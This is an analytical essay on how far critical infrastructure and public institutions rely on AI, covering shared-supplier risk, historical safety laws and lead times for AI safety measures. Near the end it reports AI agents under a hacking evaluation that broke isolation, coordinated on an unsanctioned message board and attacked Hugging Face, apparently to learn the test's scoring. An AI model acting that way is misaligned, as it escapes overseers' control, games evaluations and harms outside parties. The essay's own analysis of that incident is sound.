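If no model is available, people have to do the work themselves, and they may have become worse at it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, found some evidence of this among Polish doctors who look for precancerous growths in the bowel. They studied four centres that had begun using AI to highlight suspicious areas during some examinations. Before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 per cent of patients. Three months after its introduction, they found one in 22.4 per cent of patients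 examined without AI. The study was not a randomised trial, and something else, such as a heavier workload, could explain part of the fall. If AI caused it, a few months of regular use were enough to make doctors worse at working without AI, even though they had years of experience and still examined some patients without it.

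## Reliance on AI in critical infrastructure and public institutions

AI can advise a person who makes the decision, monitor equipment and raise an alarm, or control something directly. In critical infrastructure it mostly advises and monitors, and it has spread much further in offices than in control rooms.

Software can be indispensable even if it only monitors equipment. On 14 August 2003 the alarm system failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, so the operators did not realise that their power lines were failing. About two hours later some 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Investigators also blamed overgrown trees and poor monitoring by the regional coordinator, but a working alarm would have given the operators time to act.

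The table gives a rough picture of each sector, based mainly on American practice.

| Sector | What AI mostly does | What people can fall back on | Approval before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Forecasts demand, inspects equipment, finds faults | Older forecasting methods, slower manual searches | No general approval for AI, though reliability standards apply |
| Water | Small trials, office work | Operators run the plant as before | None specific to AI, though water-quality limits apply |
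| Banking and markets | Detects fraud, scores risks, assists staff | Manual review of fewer cases, a halt to trading | Supervisors hold the firm responsible for its models |
| Hospitals | Writes notes, flags patients at risk, helps read scans | Typing, doctors' own judgement | Regulator's review for many diagnostic tools, none for office software |
| Telecoms | Tunes networks, predicts faults, answers customers | Fixed settings, engineers, call centres | No general approval for AI |
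| Road transport | Drives taxis in some cities | The car stops and staff collect it | State permits |
| Government agencies | Searches, summarises, finds patterns | Staff, if enough remain | Risk checks for "high-impact" uses |
| Courts | Helps with research, drafts and transcripts | Clerks and judges | Each court's or judge's own rules |
| Defence | Summarises intelligence, picks out objects in images | Analysts | Security clearance for software, senior review for some weapons |

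### Electricity and water

Power companies use AI most for prediction. L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out* reports that 62 per cent of surveyed utilities used AI to forecast demand, 53 per cent to monitor equipment and predict repairs, and 48 per cent for customer service. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, says in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) that machine learning gives its operators forecasts and recommendations that help them decide faster.

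Utilities' use of AI seems most mature where a failure would do the least damage. In *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a white paper from the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) graded uses of AI by the harm an attack or malfunction could cause. They rated predicting repairs lowest, locating faults moderate to high, and letting AI control the grid by itself highest. An April 2026 survey of 60 American utilities, described in T&D World's *Deloitte*, found that the most mature uses were inspecting assets, monitoring their condition, detecting faults early and managing outages.

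Outage management fits this pattern less well. Stewart and colleagues think a utility that lost its fault-location tool could probably find faults by hand, but that losing its outage management system would leave customers without power for longer.

A few systems already act automatically. Entergy Louisiana uses AI and smart meter data to predict which transformers are about to fail, and the system can also reroute power around a problem. It has reportedly prevented 536 outages and saved more than 48,000 minutes of interruption, or about 90 minutes per outage. If it stopped working, such outages would return, but the company's engineers could still repair transformers. California's grid operator is more cautious and is still piloting an assistant that helps staff sift through outage reports, a job they have always done by hand.

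A manual fallback can stop working well enough even if staff still know how to use it. Utilities used to forecast demand mainly from the weather and the time of day, but a large data centre's demand depends on how much computing its customers want. Stewart and colleagues expect the number of decisions this requires to exceed what human operators can process. A power company could then come to depend on AI because the old method is no longer adequate.

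Water utilities use AI much less. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations* (2023) surveyed a random sample of 49 large American utilities and found that 12 had used AI, all in experiments or partial systems. Most of the others planned to use it within five years or thought they might. WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (August 2026) put the share of utilities using AI at scale at 2 per cent. That is about two of its 100 respondents, so the true share could easily be twice as high or close to zero. Either way, very few water utilities would have trouble supplying water without AI.

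### Banks and markets

Finance is much further ahead. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, describes AI as rapidly becoming "a central, structural component" of the financial system. The best British figures are older and come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority. It found that 75 per cent of firms used AI in 2024 and another 10 per cent planned to within three years.

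In 2022, 58 per cent of firms used AI and another 14 per cent planned to within three years, which would have brought the total to 72 per cent by 2025. The actual share passed that level in 2024, although the two surveys did not question exactly the same firms. The 2024 figures predate most of today's AI agents. The two regulators ran another survey that stayed open until 31 July 2026, according to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026).

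More than half of the AI uses that firms reported to the Bank of England involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 per cent involved decisions made without any human involvement. A bank that lost its fraud detector could ask staff to check payments, but it would have to slow payments down or check fewer of them. In trading, people cannot match the software's speed, so the fallback is to stop trading.

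### Hospitals

AI has spread fastest in hospitals through "ambient" tools, which listen to consultations and draft the doctor's notes. *The deployment has already happened*, a newsletter article by iccn, cites industry data from January 2026 and reports that two-thirds of hospitals using records software from the American company Epic also use ambient tools. More than 85 per cent of Epic's customers use at least one of its AI features. These figures count hospitals, so they don't measure how many doctors use the tools.

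Doctors who lost an ambient note-taking tool could go back to typing their notes. But a hospital that had used the time saved to book more patients would have to cancel appointments or ask its doctors to work longer, so its dependence would come more from the fuller schedule than from the software.

Diagnostic tools face more scrutiny. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved more than 1,200 clinical AI systems, up from about 40 ten years ago, according to City Journal. Most of them help doctors read scans, and some may have hardly any users. Stanford Medicine (2025) points out that the agency's authority does not cover administrative software or many of the systems that advise doctors on treatment. Trial results may also be out of date, since a company may have changed its tool by the time a trial of it ends.

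### Telecoms and transport

Phone companies use machine learning to adjust antennas, switch off radio equipment when few people are calling, and predict faults. American regulators require them to report large outages but not the software they use to run their networks, so the public record shows when a network failed but little about how much it relied on AI. If the AI stopped, a base station could revert to fixed settings and serve its customers less efficiently.

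Self-driving taxis are the clearest case of AI in direct control. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has carried members of the public in Phoenix without a driver since 2020, and in California it needs permits from two state agencies. When a car can't handle a situation, it stops or requests advice from a remote worker. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off many traffic lights. The cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but many requested confirmation from remote staff that it was safe to go. The staff could easily help a few cars at a time, but they could not keep up with requests from across the fleet. Cars stood still at junctions, and Waymo suspended the service.

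Certification rules for aircraft software expect engineers to trace each part of a program back to a written requirement, and nobody can do that for the millions of learned numbers in a neural network.

### Government agencies, courts and the military

American federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses. The 2025 edition lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, more than double the 1,757 of the year before (Government Executive, *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, 2026). NASA reported 425 uses, an increase of about 2,260 per cent according to FedScoop, which implies that it listed only 18 the year before. NASA alone therefore accounts for more than a fifth of the total increase. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution said the rise probably reflects both better reporting and new uses, as well as NASA's increase.

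Agencies had deployed or piloted only 1,818 of the uses, about half, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Common uses include summarising, finding patterns in data and running chatbots. Such a count gives a chatbot for one office the same weight as a system that screens millions of benefit claims.

The inventory's "high-impact" label is more informative, because agencies apply it when AI is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) counts 445 such systems, or 12 per cent of the total, excluding 110 that agencies first presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet minimum safety requirements for these systems. MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* reports that the FBI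 had not completed the required impact assessment for any of its nine high-impact uses when the Justice Department published its inventory.

In courts, AI mostly helps with research and paperwork, and a judge still signs the ruling. Some American courts also use risk scores when deciding on bail or sentences, but many of these scores come from simple statistical formulas.

Militaries use automated systems both to advise people and to control weapons. The Pentagon used Claude mainly to summarise information, and replacing it took months. Since 1980, the US Navy has had Phalanx, a gun that can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself, though it does not use modern AI. The Navy accepted automatic control because a sailor would be too slow, which also means that no manual fallback works as well.

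### Do safety-critical uses spread slowest?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI spreads especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Their evidence is about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about people, such as predicting which defendants are likely to reoffend or which children are at risk of abuse. Most of these used simple statistical methods that are decades old. They conclude that in such areas diffusion "lags decades behind innovation", and they give safety as a major reason, because the more complex a model is, the harder it is to test under all the conditions in which it will be used.

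Much of the evidence from infrastructure suggests that adoption of AI will be slow. Utilities let AI inspect transformers long before they let it run the grid, and British financial firms almost always keep a person involved. Engineers who design dangerous machinery have methods for showing that it will behave safely, which the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes as the product of decades of research and practice. These methods are hard to apply to a system that learned its behaviour from data. The New Lines Institute's *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* argues that this difficulty has sharply limited the economic effects of machine learning and will continue to do so.

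Operators also have to worry about liability. If an AI-enabled device causes a blackout, Stewart and colleagues note, it may be unclear whether the manufacturer, the AI vendor, the utility or the operator is liable. In medicine, doctors usually carry the risk, which could make them reluctant to rely on AI where malpractice claims are common. But Straight Arrow News' *Move fast and heal things?* raises the possibility that courts will one day find a doctor negligent for ignoring a correct AI recommendation. Such rulings would push hospitals towards AI.

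Safety concerns slow adoption only if someone has to act on them. Epic sells a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports that 170 hospitals and care providers had adopted it since 2017, and that it did not need FDA review. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on their own hospital's patients. It missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had the condition. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the tool as a reason for caution, but hospitals had already been adopting it for this safety-critical use for years before that test was published.

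Office uses face fewer obstacles in the same organisations. According to S&P Global, 35 per cent of energy and utility companies described generative AI as "fully integrated" across the organisation, compared with 23 per cent for pattern recognition, which is decades older. These self-reported figures look high beside those for water, but the ranking of the two technologies is still informative. At a meeting of about 70 utility executives and engineers, participants also distinguished AI for tasks such as searching documents from AI for operations, which they agreed needs greater caution. Bits & Watts Initiative's *Electric utilities can use AI to improve service* adds that the main obstacle is often scattered data, not the AI model. Safety is therefore only one reason for the delay in operations.

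Narayanan and Kapoor's claim holds up well for AI that controls something dangerous, but poorly for AI that only gives advice about it. Buyers of advisory tools can often avoid the approval process because a person still makes the final decision. Yet a person with little time or no other source of information may be unable in practice to overrule the advice, even when formally in charge, as FirstEnergy's operators were throughout the afternoon of the blackout.

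Even approved AI products have not displaced the people whose work they do. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five years. Narayanan notes that the number of radiologists is projected to grow for decades, though no one has identified an ability at which they beat AI. For now, hospitals can still fall back on radiologists without having planned for it.

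### How reliance can outrun adoption

Surveys and inventories count only the AI use that organisations know about and are willing to report. They can miss an organisation that relies on AI built into a product it bought or used unofficially by its staff. Even an accurate count can understate the risk if many operators share a supplier.

#### AI inside other products

According to Stewart and colleagues, a power company can adopt AI by building it, buying a product that contains it, or installing equipment, such as smart meters, that runs it. Large utilities can test several tools and ask suppliers for changes, while small ones usually take what is on offer. Regulators watch small utilities less closely, so many have moved to cloud services faster than large ones, and Stewart and colleagues think the same is probably happening with AI. The utilities with the fewest staff to check an AI system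 may therefore be among the first to rely on it.

AI built into equipment can reach many places at once. Itron, an American meter maker, is adding Nvidia processors to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices on electricity networks. The processors would let a meter forecast local demand or detect a fault without contacting a central computer. A utility might get these functions by replacing its meters, without separately deciding to adopt AI.

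AI also enters public agencies through office software. The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) lists no reportable uses beyond those in commercial products such as Microsoft's Copilot. Between 1 and 100 people use these products to transcribe meetings, sort incoming email and write first drafts. Had the Commission counted only its own projects, it would have reported no uses.

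Regulators have some evidence that the share of AI bought from outside suppliers is growing. In the Bank of England's survey, it rose from 17 per cent of all AI uses in 2022 to a third in 2024. In control systems, a supplier's model can also become less accurate as the plant around it changes. Security agencies from seven countries warn of this, and of AI bypassing safety procedures, in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). "Operational technology" means the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and switches.

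#### Unofficial use by staff

In July 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors, including invented quotations. In letters to the Senate that October, they said that an intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT for research, against the office's policy, and that a law clerk in Wingate's had used the AI search service Perplexity to help write a draft. Both offices issued the drafts before completing their usual checks. An inventory of court software would not have listed either tool as part of how these judges decided cases.

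Two errors show that unofficial AI use can reach a court's decisions, but not how often it does. The gap between what workers and firms report suggests that such use is common across the economy, and many public services have no rules about it. The American Water Works Association's *Infrastructure replacement, financing remain top challenges for water industry* (2026) reports that 49 per cent of respondents had no policy on AI use, while 56 per cent expected generative AI to have some positive effect. At a water company without a policy, staff could draft maintenance instructions with a chatbot while managers honestly report that the plant does not use AI.

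Unofficial use of AI probably creates less dependence than an official system, because each employee can stop or switch tools separately. However, managers who do not know about it cannot prepare a fallback.

#### Shared suppliers

Operators that adopted AI independently can still lose it at the same time if they rely on the same suppliers. In the British financial survey, the three most popular suppliers made up 73 per cent of the cloud providers that firms named, 44 per cent of the model providers and 33 per cent of the data providers, according to CMS's *BoE/FCA*.

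A worked example shows why adoption figures alone can mislead. Suppose a country has many equally sized electricity companies. In the first case, 10 per cent of them use AI, and all buy it from one supplier. In the second, 50 per cent use AI, and five suppliers each serve 10 per cent of all companies. Each supplier independently has a 5 per cent chance of one long failure a year. A company whose supplier fails has no fallback and loses the function that AI performed. The third case is like the second, except that all five suppliers run on one cloud service and only the cloud can fail, also with a 5 per cent chance a year.

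| | 10% adopt, one supplier | 50% adopt, five suppliers | 50% adopt, five suppliers on one cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies hit by a single failure | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of at least one failure in a year | 5% | 23% | 5% |
| Average share of companies hit per year | 0.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Adoption is five times higher in the second case than in the first. The worst single failure is the same size, but failures are more frequent, so the average loss is also five times higher. Someone worried about total losses should prefer the first case. Someone worried only about a national emergency would see little difference between the two, except for the small chance that two suppliers fail together. The third case has the same average loss as the second, but the whole loss comes from one event.

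One large failure is usually worse than several small ones that add up to the same size. When Lancaster lost power, engineers could borrow generators because other places did not need them. If harm grows with the square of the share of companies hit, failures that hit 5 times as many companies but happen a fifth as often do 5 times as much harm on average. Failures that hit 25 times as many companies but happen a twenty-fifth as often do 25 times as much.

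The size of the worst failure from a single supplier is easy to calculate:

share of operators hit = share that adopt × largest supplier's share of adopters

In British finance, the three largest cloud providers have a combined share of 73 per cent, so the largest must have at least a third of that, or about 24 per cent. If each firm used only one cloud provider for its AI, a failure of the largest would affect at least 24 per cent of the 75 per cent of firms that use AI, or 18 per cent of all firms. Many firms use several providers, which could reduce the effect of a failure if they can move work between them, or make failures more frequent if they need all of them.

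The assumption that operators are equal in size also matters. ERCOT manages about 90 per cent of the electricity used in Texas, so its choice of forecasting tool affects far more people there than the choices of dozens of rural cooperatives.

Operators that share a model can also have problems while it is working. Stewart and colleagues list synchronised responses among the dangers of AI on the grid. If thousands of batteries use the same model to decide when to sell power, they may all sell at once and upset the balance between supply and demand. Having five suppliers would reduce this risk only if their models behave differently.

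### How long earlier technologies took to enter these sectors

Older technologies entered dangerous work at very different speeds. The table lists the first notable use in each case, with time measured from when the technology was first available, or from AlexNet in 2012 for AI.

| Technology | Starting year | Safety-critical use | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | Directing trains on an American railway, about 1907 | 31 |
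| Commercial computer | 1951 | Controlling part of a Texaco oil refinery, 1959 | 8 |
| Commercial computer | 1951 | Connecting calls in a public telephone exchange, 1965 | 14 |
| Commercial computer | 1951 | Flying an airliner, the Airbus A320, 1988 | 37 |
| Deep learning | 2012 | Diagnosing an eye disease without a doctor reading the image, 2018 | 6 |
| Deep learning | 2012 | Driving taxis for the public without a driver, 2020 | 8 |

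AI has so far reached its first safety-critical uses about as quickly as the fastest of the older cases, which is evidence against a general lag of decades. The comparison makes AI look somewhat faster than it was, because it starts in 2012, decades after researchers began working on neural networks and self-driving cars. It also includes only uses that succeeded, and doesn't show how long the typical refinery, railway or hospital took to follow.

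The railways were slow to adopt the telephone mainly because they already had the telegraph, which dispatchers trusted and which left a written record of each order, rather than because the telephone worked poorly. They began to switch around the time a 1907 law limited telegraph operators' working hours and made them more expensive. A control room with a reliable older system could similarly go without AI for years and then adopt it quickly when staff become scarce.

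Operators also kept a fallback for some time after adopting a new technology. In the A320, computers carry out the pilot's commands, but Airbus kept mechanical links to the rudder and part of the tail so a crew could hold the aircraft steady during a complete computer failure. The A380, which entered service in 2007, has an electrical backup instead.

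## How much time the lags leave for safety measures

Airbus had the A320's mechanical backup ready before the aircraft carried its first passenger, so no traveller ever depended on the computers without it. That margin is the lead time for safety:

lead time = year dependence sets in − year the measure takes effect

It is hard to date when an organisation comes to depend on a technology and when a safety measure takes effect. Dependence develops one function at a time. A measure takes effect only when it changes what operators do, which can happen years after a legislature passes the law, or not at all.

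Adoption lags help only a little in estimating when society will depend on AI, because the interval between adoption and dependence varies widely. They don't help in estimating when safety measures will be ready. Anyone who argues from a 45-year lag that there is plenty of time also needs to know how long those measures take, and the history of earlier safety rules is a better guide to that.

### When earlier safety rules arrived

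The first federal safety law in the United States covered steamboats, and Congress passed it 31 years after Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful one in 1807. The first deadly boiler explosion came less than a decade after Fulton's launch, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. After an explosion killed 13 people in New York harbour in 1824, Congress considered banning high-pressure boilers but did not act. In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* blew up near Memphis, killing about 60. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers exploded, and its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry. A bill to require inspections failed in 1832. Congress passed the law in 1838, after an explosion on the *Moselle* killed 151 people near Cincinnati.

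*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) compared explosions with traffic on the western rivers and found that that law had no measurable effect. The act, available on GovInfo, barred inspectors from having a stake in making steam engines. But their only pay was a $5 fee from the owner of each boat they inspected, and the law gave them no criteria for an inspection. In 1852 Congress passed a new law under which the government paid the inspectors. They had to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure, and they could license engineers.

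The second law reduced explosions. Between 1853 and 1860 the western rivers had on average about 63 per cent fewer explosions per mile travelled than the earlier trend predicted. The gap shrank from 77 per cent in 1853 to 42 per cent in 1860 because the predicted rate was falling anyway. Langlois and colleagues tried dating the improvement to 1854 or 1856, and those dates fitted nearly as well, so something else in the 1850s may have caused part of it.

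Steamboats had been getting safer long before 1852. Explosions per mile fell tenfold between 1825 and 1852 as builders adopted stronger iron, better gauges, and pumps that kept water flowing into the boiler while a boat was docked. But travel grew fortyfold over the same years. The estimates by Langlois and colleagues imply that deaths rose from about 18 a year in the late 1820s to about 180 a year around 1850. An industry can make each journey safer and still kill more people every year if use grows faster than safety improves. (The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* counts more than 700 deaths in the eight months before the second law. That is hard to reconcile with about 240 on the western rivers in the whole of 1852, even allowing for accidents elsewhere.)

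Cars took longer. The Duryea brothers sold the first batch of American-made cars in 1896, and by 1960 most Americans drove to work. States had licensed drivers since the early 1900s, but no general national law governed how safe a car had to be until 1966, when about 50,000 people died on American roads. The first broad set of standards applied to cars built from January 1968. Deaths per vehicle-mile had already fallen by 70 per cent between the mid-1920s and 1967, and they fell by about half over the next twenty years, according to National Safety Council figures reproduced by Langlois and colleagues.

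In aviation, by contrast, federal regulation came before widespread use. Scheduled passenger flights began in Florida in 1914, and in 1926 Congress put the Commerce Department in charge of licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and setting traffic rules. Airlines carried only about 6,000 passengers that year. The industry had asked for the law because fear of crashes kept customers away. By 1930 airlines were carrying around 400,000 passengers, though better aircraft and mail contracts contributed a lot to that growth. Congress had to legislate again in 1958, two years after a collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon killed 128 people.

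The power grid is the slowest case. On 9 November 1965 a blackout cut off about 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario, some of them for 13 hours. In response, utilities formed a council in 1968 to write reliability rules, but its members could break them without penalty. After the blackout of 2003, investigators found that FirstEnergy and others had broken several of the rules. Congress made reliability rules mandatory in 2005, and the first 83 became enforceable in June 2007, nearly 42 years after the 1965 blackout but less than four years after the 2003 one.

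| Technology in the US | First commercial use | Effective national rules | Years between | Did Americans depend on it by then? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats | 1807 | 1852 | 45 | Probably, on the western rivers |
| Cars | 1896 | 1968 | 72 | Yes |
| Air travel | 1914 | 1926 | 12 | No |
| Power grid | 1882 | 2007 | 125 | Yes, for decades |

In three of the four cases, the rules came after society had come to depend on the technology. The true proportion may be lower, because these are famous cases and historians are more likely to write about a safety law that followed a catastrophe than one that prevented it. Governments also now have safety agencies, which they mostly lacked in 1838, and an existing agency can write a rule faster than Congress can pass a law.

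Airlines wanted safety rules to reassure passengers, and western steamboat owners supported the 1852 law partly because the government would take over the cost of inspections. Rules may come early when the companies they cover expect to gain from them.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge gave a general reason why safety measures come late. While a technology is young, people can still change it, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow", a phrase that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that control becomes costly because people and institutions arrange their behaviour around the technology and acquire an interest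 in keeping it.

The Collingridge dilemma differs slightly from the pacing problem, the tendency of law to lag behind invention, though writers on technology policy often treat them as the same. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) calls the dilemma more or less a restatement of the pacing problem. Legislators who worked fast enough would eliminate the pacing problem, but they would still face the Collingridge dilemma because they would not know what to put in the law.

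Steamboats fit half of the dilemma. Congress's 1838 law did not tell inspectors what to check, and many engineers did not understand why boilers burst. The Franklin Institute had worked out much of the answer by 1836, but it printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and lawmakers were still arguing over the causes in 1848. Hardly anyone on the rivers had the findings until 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents put long extracts into a report with a print run of 10,000.

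The other half fits badly. By 1852 the western rivers carried forty times the traffic of 1825, which on Collingridge's account should have made control very difficult, yet the stricter law passed with support from both parties and many owners. This was partly because of what the law required. A yearly pressure test is cheap to add to an existing boat, whereas replacing every high-pressure boiler, as some in Congress had wanted in 1824, would have meant rebuilding the western fleet. Late control is much easier when people can add a safety measure to existing equipment than when they must remove or redesign something.

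AI safety measures differ in how late they can be introduced. A government can require outside testing or incident reports long after AI is in wide use. It would find it far harder to make a hospital return AI's work to people once the hospital has reorganised around AI, particularly if the staff who used to do that work have gone. Some harms also show earlier than others. Courts noticed invented quotations in rulings within a few years of ChatGPT's release, but a gradual loss of skill among doctors, or many operators failing at once because they share a supplier, becomes visible only after heavy use.

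Collingridge still offered advice for controlling technology under ignorance, which Genus and Stirling emphasise. He recommended keeping several technical options open, preferring many small units to a few huge ones, and choosing systems that tolerate mistakes and that people can correct later. The Pentagon followed the same logic when it approved several AI models in advance after its trouble replacing Claude. This advice improves the lead time by shortening the wait between discovering a harm and fixing it, so it works even if nobody can predict the harm.

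### Lead times for AI

The next table shows the lead time in years if society comes to depend on AI 5, 10 or 20 years after ChatGPT's release in 2022 and safety measures take 1, 5 or 10 years from 2026.

| Measure takes effect | Dependence in 2027 | Dependence in 2032 | Dependence in 2042 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 (after 1 year) | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| 2031 (after 5 years) | −4 | 1 | 11 |
| 2036 (after 10 years) | −9 | −4 | 6 |

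A safety measure that takes ten years to put in place is ready in time only in the case where dependence takes twenty years. A measure that takes one year is ready in time in every case, but with no margin in the earliest. Delaying a measure by a year shortens the lead time by as much as adoption happening a year faster, and governments have much more control over the delay than over the speed of adoption.

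The same subtraction works for real safety measures, but it uses calendar years, so each figure could be wrong by most of a year.

| Measure | Takes effect | Dependence in 2027 | Dependence in 2032 | Dependence in 2042 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own 14-day wait | 2026 | 1 | 6 | 16 |
| EU duties for stand-alone high-risk AI | December 2027 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| EU duties for AI inside regulated products | August 2028 | −1 | 4 | 14 |
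| A technical standard begun now | About 2029 | −2 | 3 | 13 |
| EU duties for AI meant for public authorities | August 2030 | −3 | 2 | 12 |
| A new law that takes as long as the EU's | 2033 | −6 | −1 | 9 |
| A 60- to 90-day wait in US law | No date | – | – | – |

#### The European Union's high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its heaviest duties, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, apply to "high-risk" systems, including some used in critical infrastructure, credit and law enforcement. Companies were due to meet most of these duties from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier delayed the deadlines (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). The latest deadline, August 2030, applies to public authorities' existing systems and was already in the 2024 Act.

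The EU postponed the dates because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up national bodies to supervise and certify AI systems, according to the recitals of the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The European Commission had requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The International Organization for Standardization estimates that a standard normally takes about three years, so the original schedule was optimistic. Companies also need time to build to a standard once they have it.

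The Commission's first proposal for the delay would have let the duties begin before the new dates if the standards were ready, according to Pinsent Masons, another law firm. The final law fixes the dates, so companies know when they must comply, but the protections will not start sooner if the standards are finished early.

The exemption for models already on sale matters more for dependence than the dates do. Cooley points out that if a company lawfully sells one unit of a system before the duties begin, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them until it changes the design significantly. A utility could therefore install thousands of AI-equipped devices in 2027 and run them for years outside the rules. Frequent changes to AI software should limit this, but equipment in the field may change less often.

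The new definition of "safety component" covers a system only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. It excludes systems meant solely to assist users or optimise performance. A grid operator's forecasting tool might therefore fall outside the definition even if the operator could no longer balance supply and demand without it. The lead time for such tools cannot be calculated because no safety measure is pending.

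The EU AI Act was slow even on its original schedule. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and its main duties for high-risk AI systems will apply more than six and a half years later. Another government that started now and took as long would finish in 2033.

#### Waiting periods between AI models

In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a different kind of measure, a speed limit on AI that improves AI. It is one of five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to help build later ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. It also delayed starting its next model's main training by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to BNN Bloomberg's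 *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026).

A waiting period can start quickly and needs no technical standard, but it takes a law to bind every company. American AI legislation has largely stalled. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January, although the White House may resist.

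The wait would also add little time for safety measures. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied from January 2027 to every improvement in a model, would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version would postpone the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

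*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers would keep using the last approved model, which is only slightly worse than the new one. These results agree with Lifland's largely because both come from the same group's model, so the two count as one estimate. Amodei had hoped for "even an extra year or two", which is longer than either delay.

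In the lead-time table, a wait of this kind would delay dependence by a few months at most. The delay would probably be shorter, because how fast organisations reorganise affects when most of them come to depend on AI more than the quality of the newest model does. The wait could matter more inside AI companies, where a few months might be enough to test a model before it writes much of its successor.

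### Does slow adoption give time?

Narayanan and Kapoor hold a careful version of the view that slow adoption is reassuring. They argue that AI's risks arise when organisations deploy it, not when researchers develop it, and that deployment gives people, from individuals to policymakers, many points at which to intervene, so the speed of capability improvements is less worrying. This provides useful lead time only if organisations, including critical ones, adopt AI slowly, AI does little serious harm before they depend on it, and somebody uses the time to put safety measures in place.

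#### Slow on average

There is good evidence that the average depth of AI use has grown slowly, since AI assists only about 6 per cent of American working hours. But we can learn little from an average about the operators whose failure would matter most. If nine of ten power companies come to depend on AI in 2042 and the other does in 2027, the average date is mid-2040. A safety measure that takes effect in 2031 then seems to be more than nine years early, but it is four years late for the first company. If that company supplies most of the region's power, the average is almost useless for judging whether the measure will come in time.

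The remedy is to work out lead times for each sector. Few water utilities would be harmed yet if AI failed, so they could prepare before they depend on it. Banks have much less time, and software teams at AI companies may have none left. All three can also take measures that need no new law: keeping a record of where they use AI, arranging a second supplier, and running the operation without AI for a day to see what breaks. These measures take about a year, so they fall in the table row with no negative numbers.

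#### Harm before dependence

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored. No customer was using the agents, and no hospital or power company relied on them.

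The break-in is a problem for the claim that risks come from deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that running hundreds of agents with a route to the internet is effectively deployment, and that better isolation, a control outside the model, would have stopped the break-in. They do argue that many limits on AI should be external. That is a fair reply, but if a laboratory test counts as deployment, then deployment is not slow, and adoption lags give no reassurance about the time available for safety measures.

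The people who died in the first steamboat explosions did not depend on steamboats, since they could have travelled some other way. Dependence prolongs harm by making a dangerous technology hard to give up, but accidents can begin with the first dangerous use. For accidents and misuse, regulators should therefore measure lead time from first use. By that standard, even American aviation law was late, because it came 12 years after the first scheduled flight.

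#### Using the time

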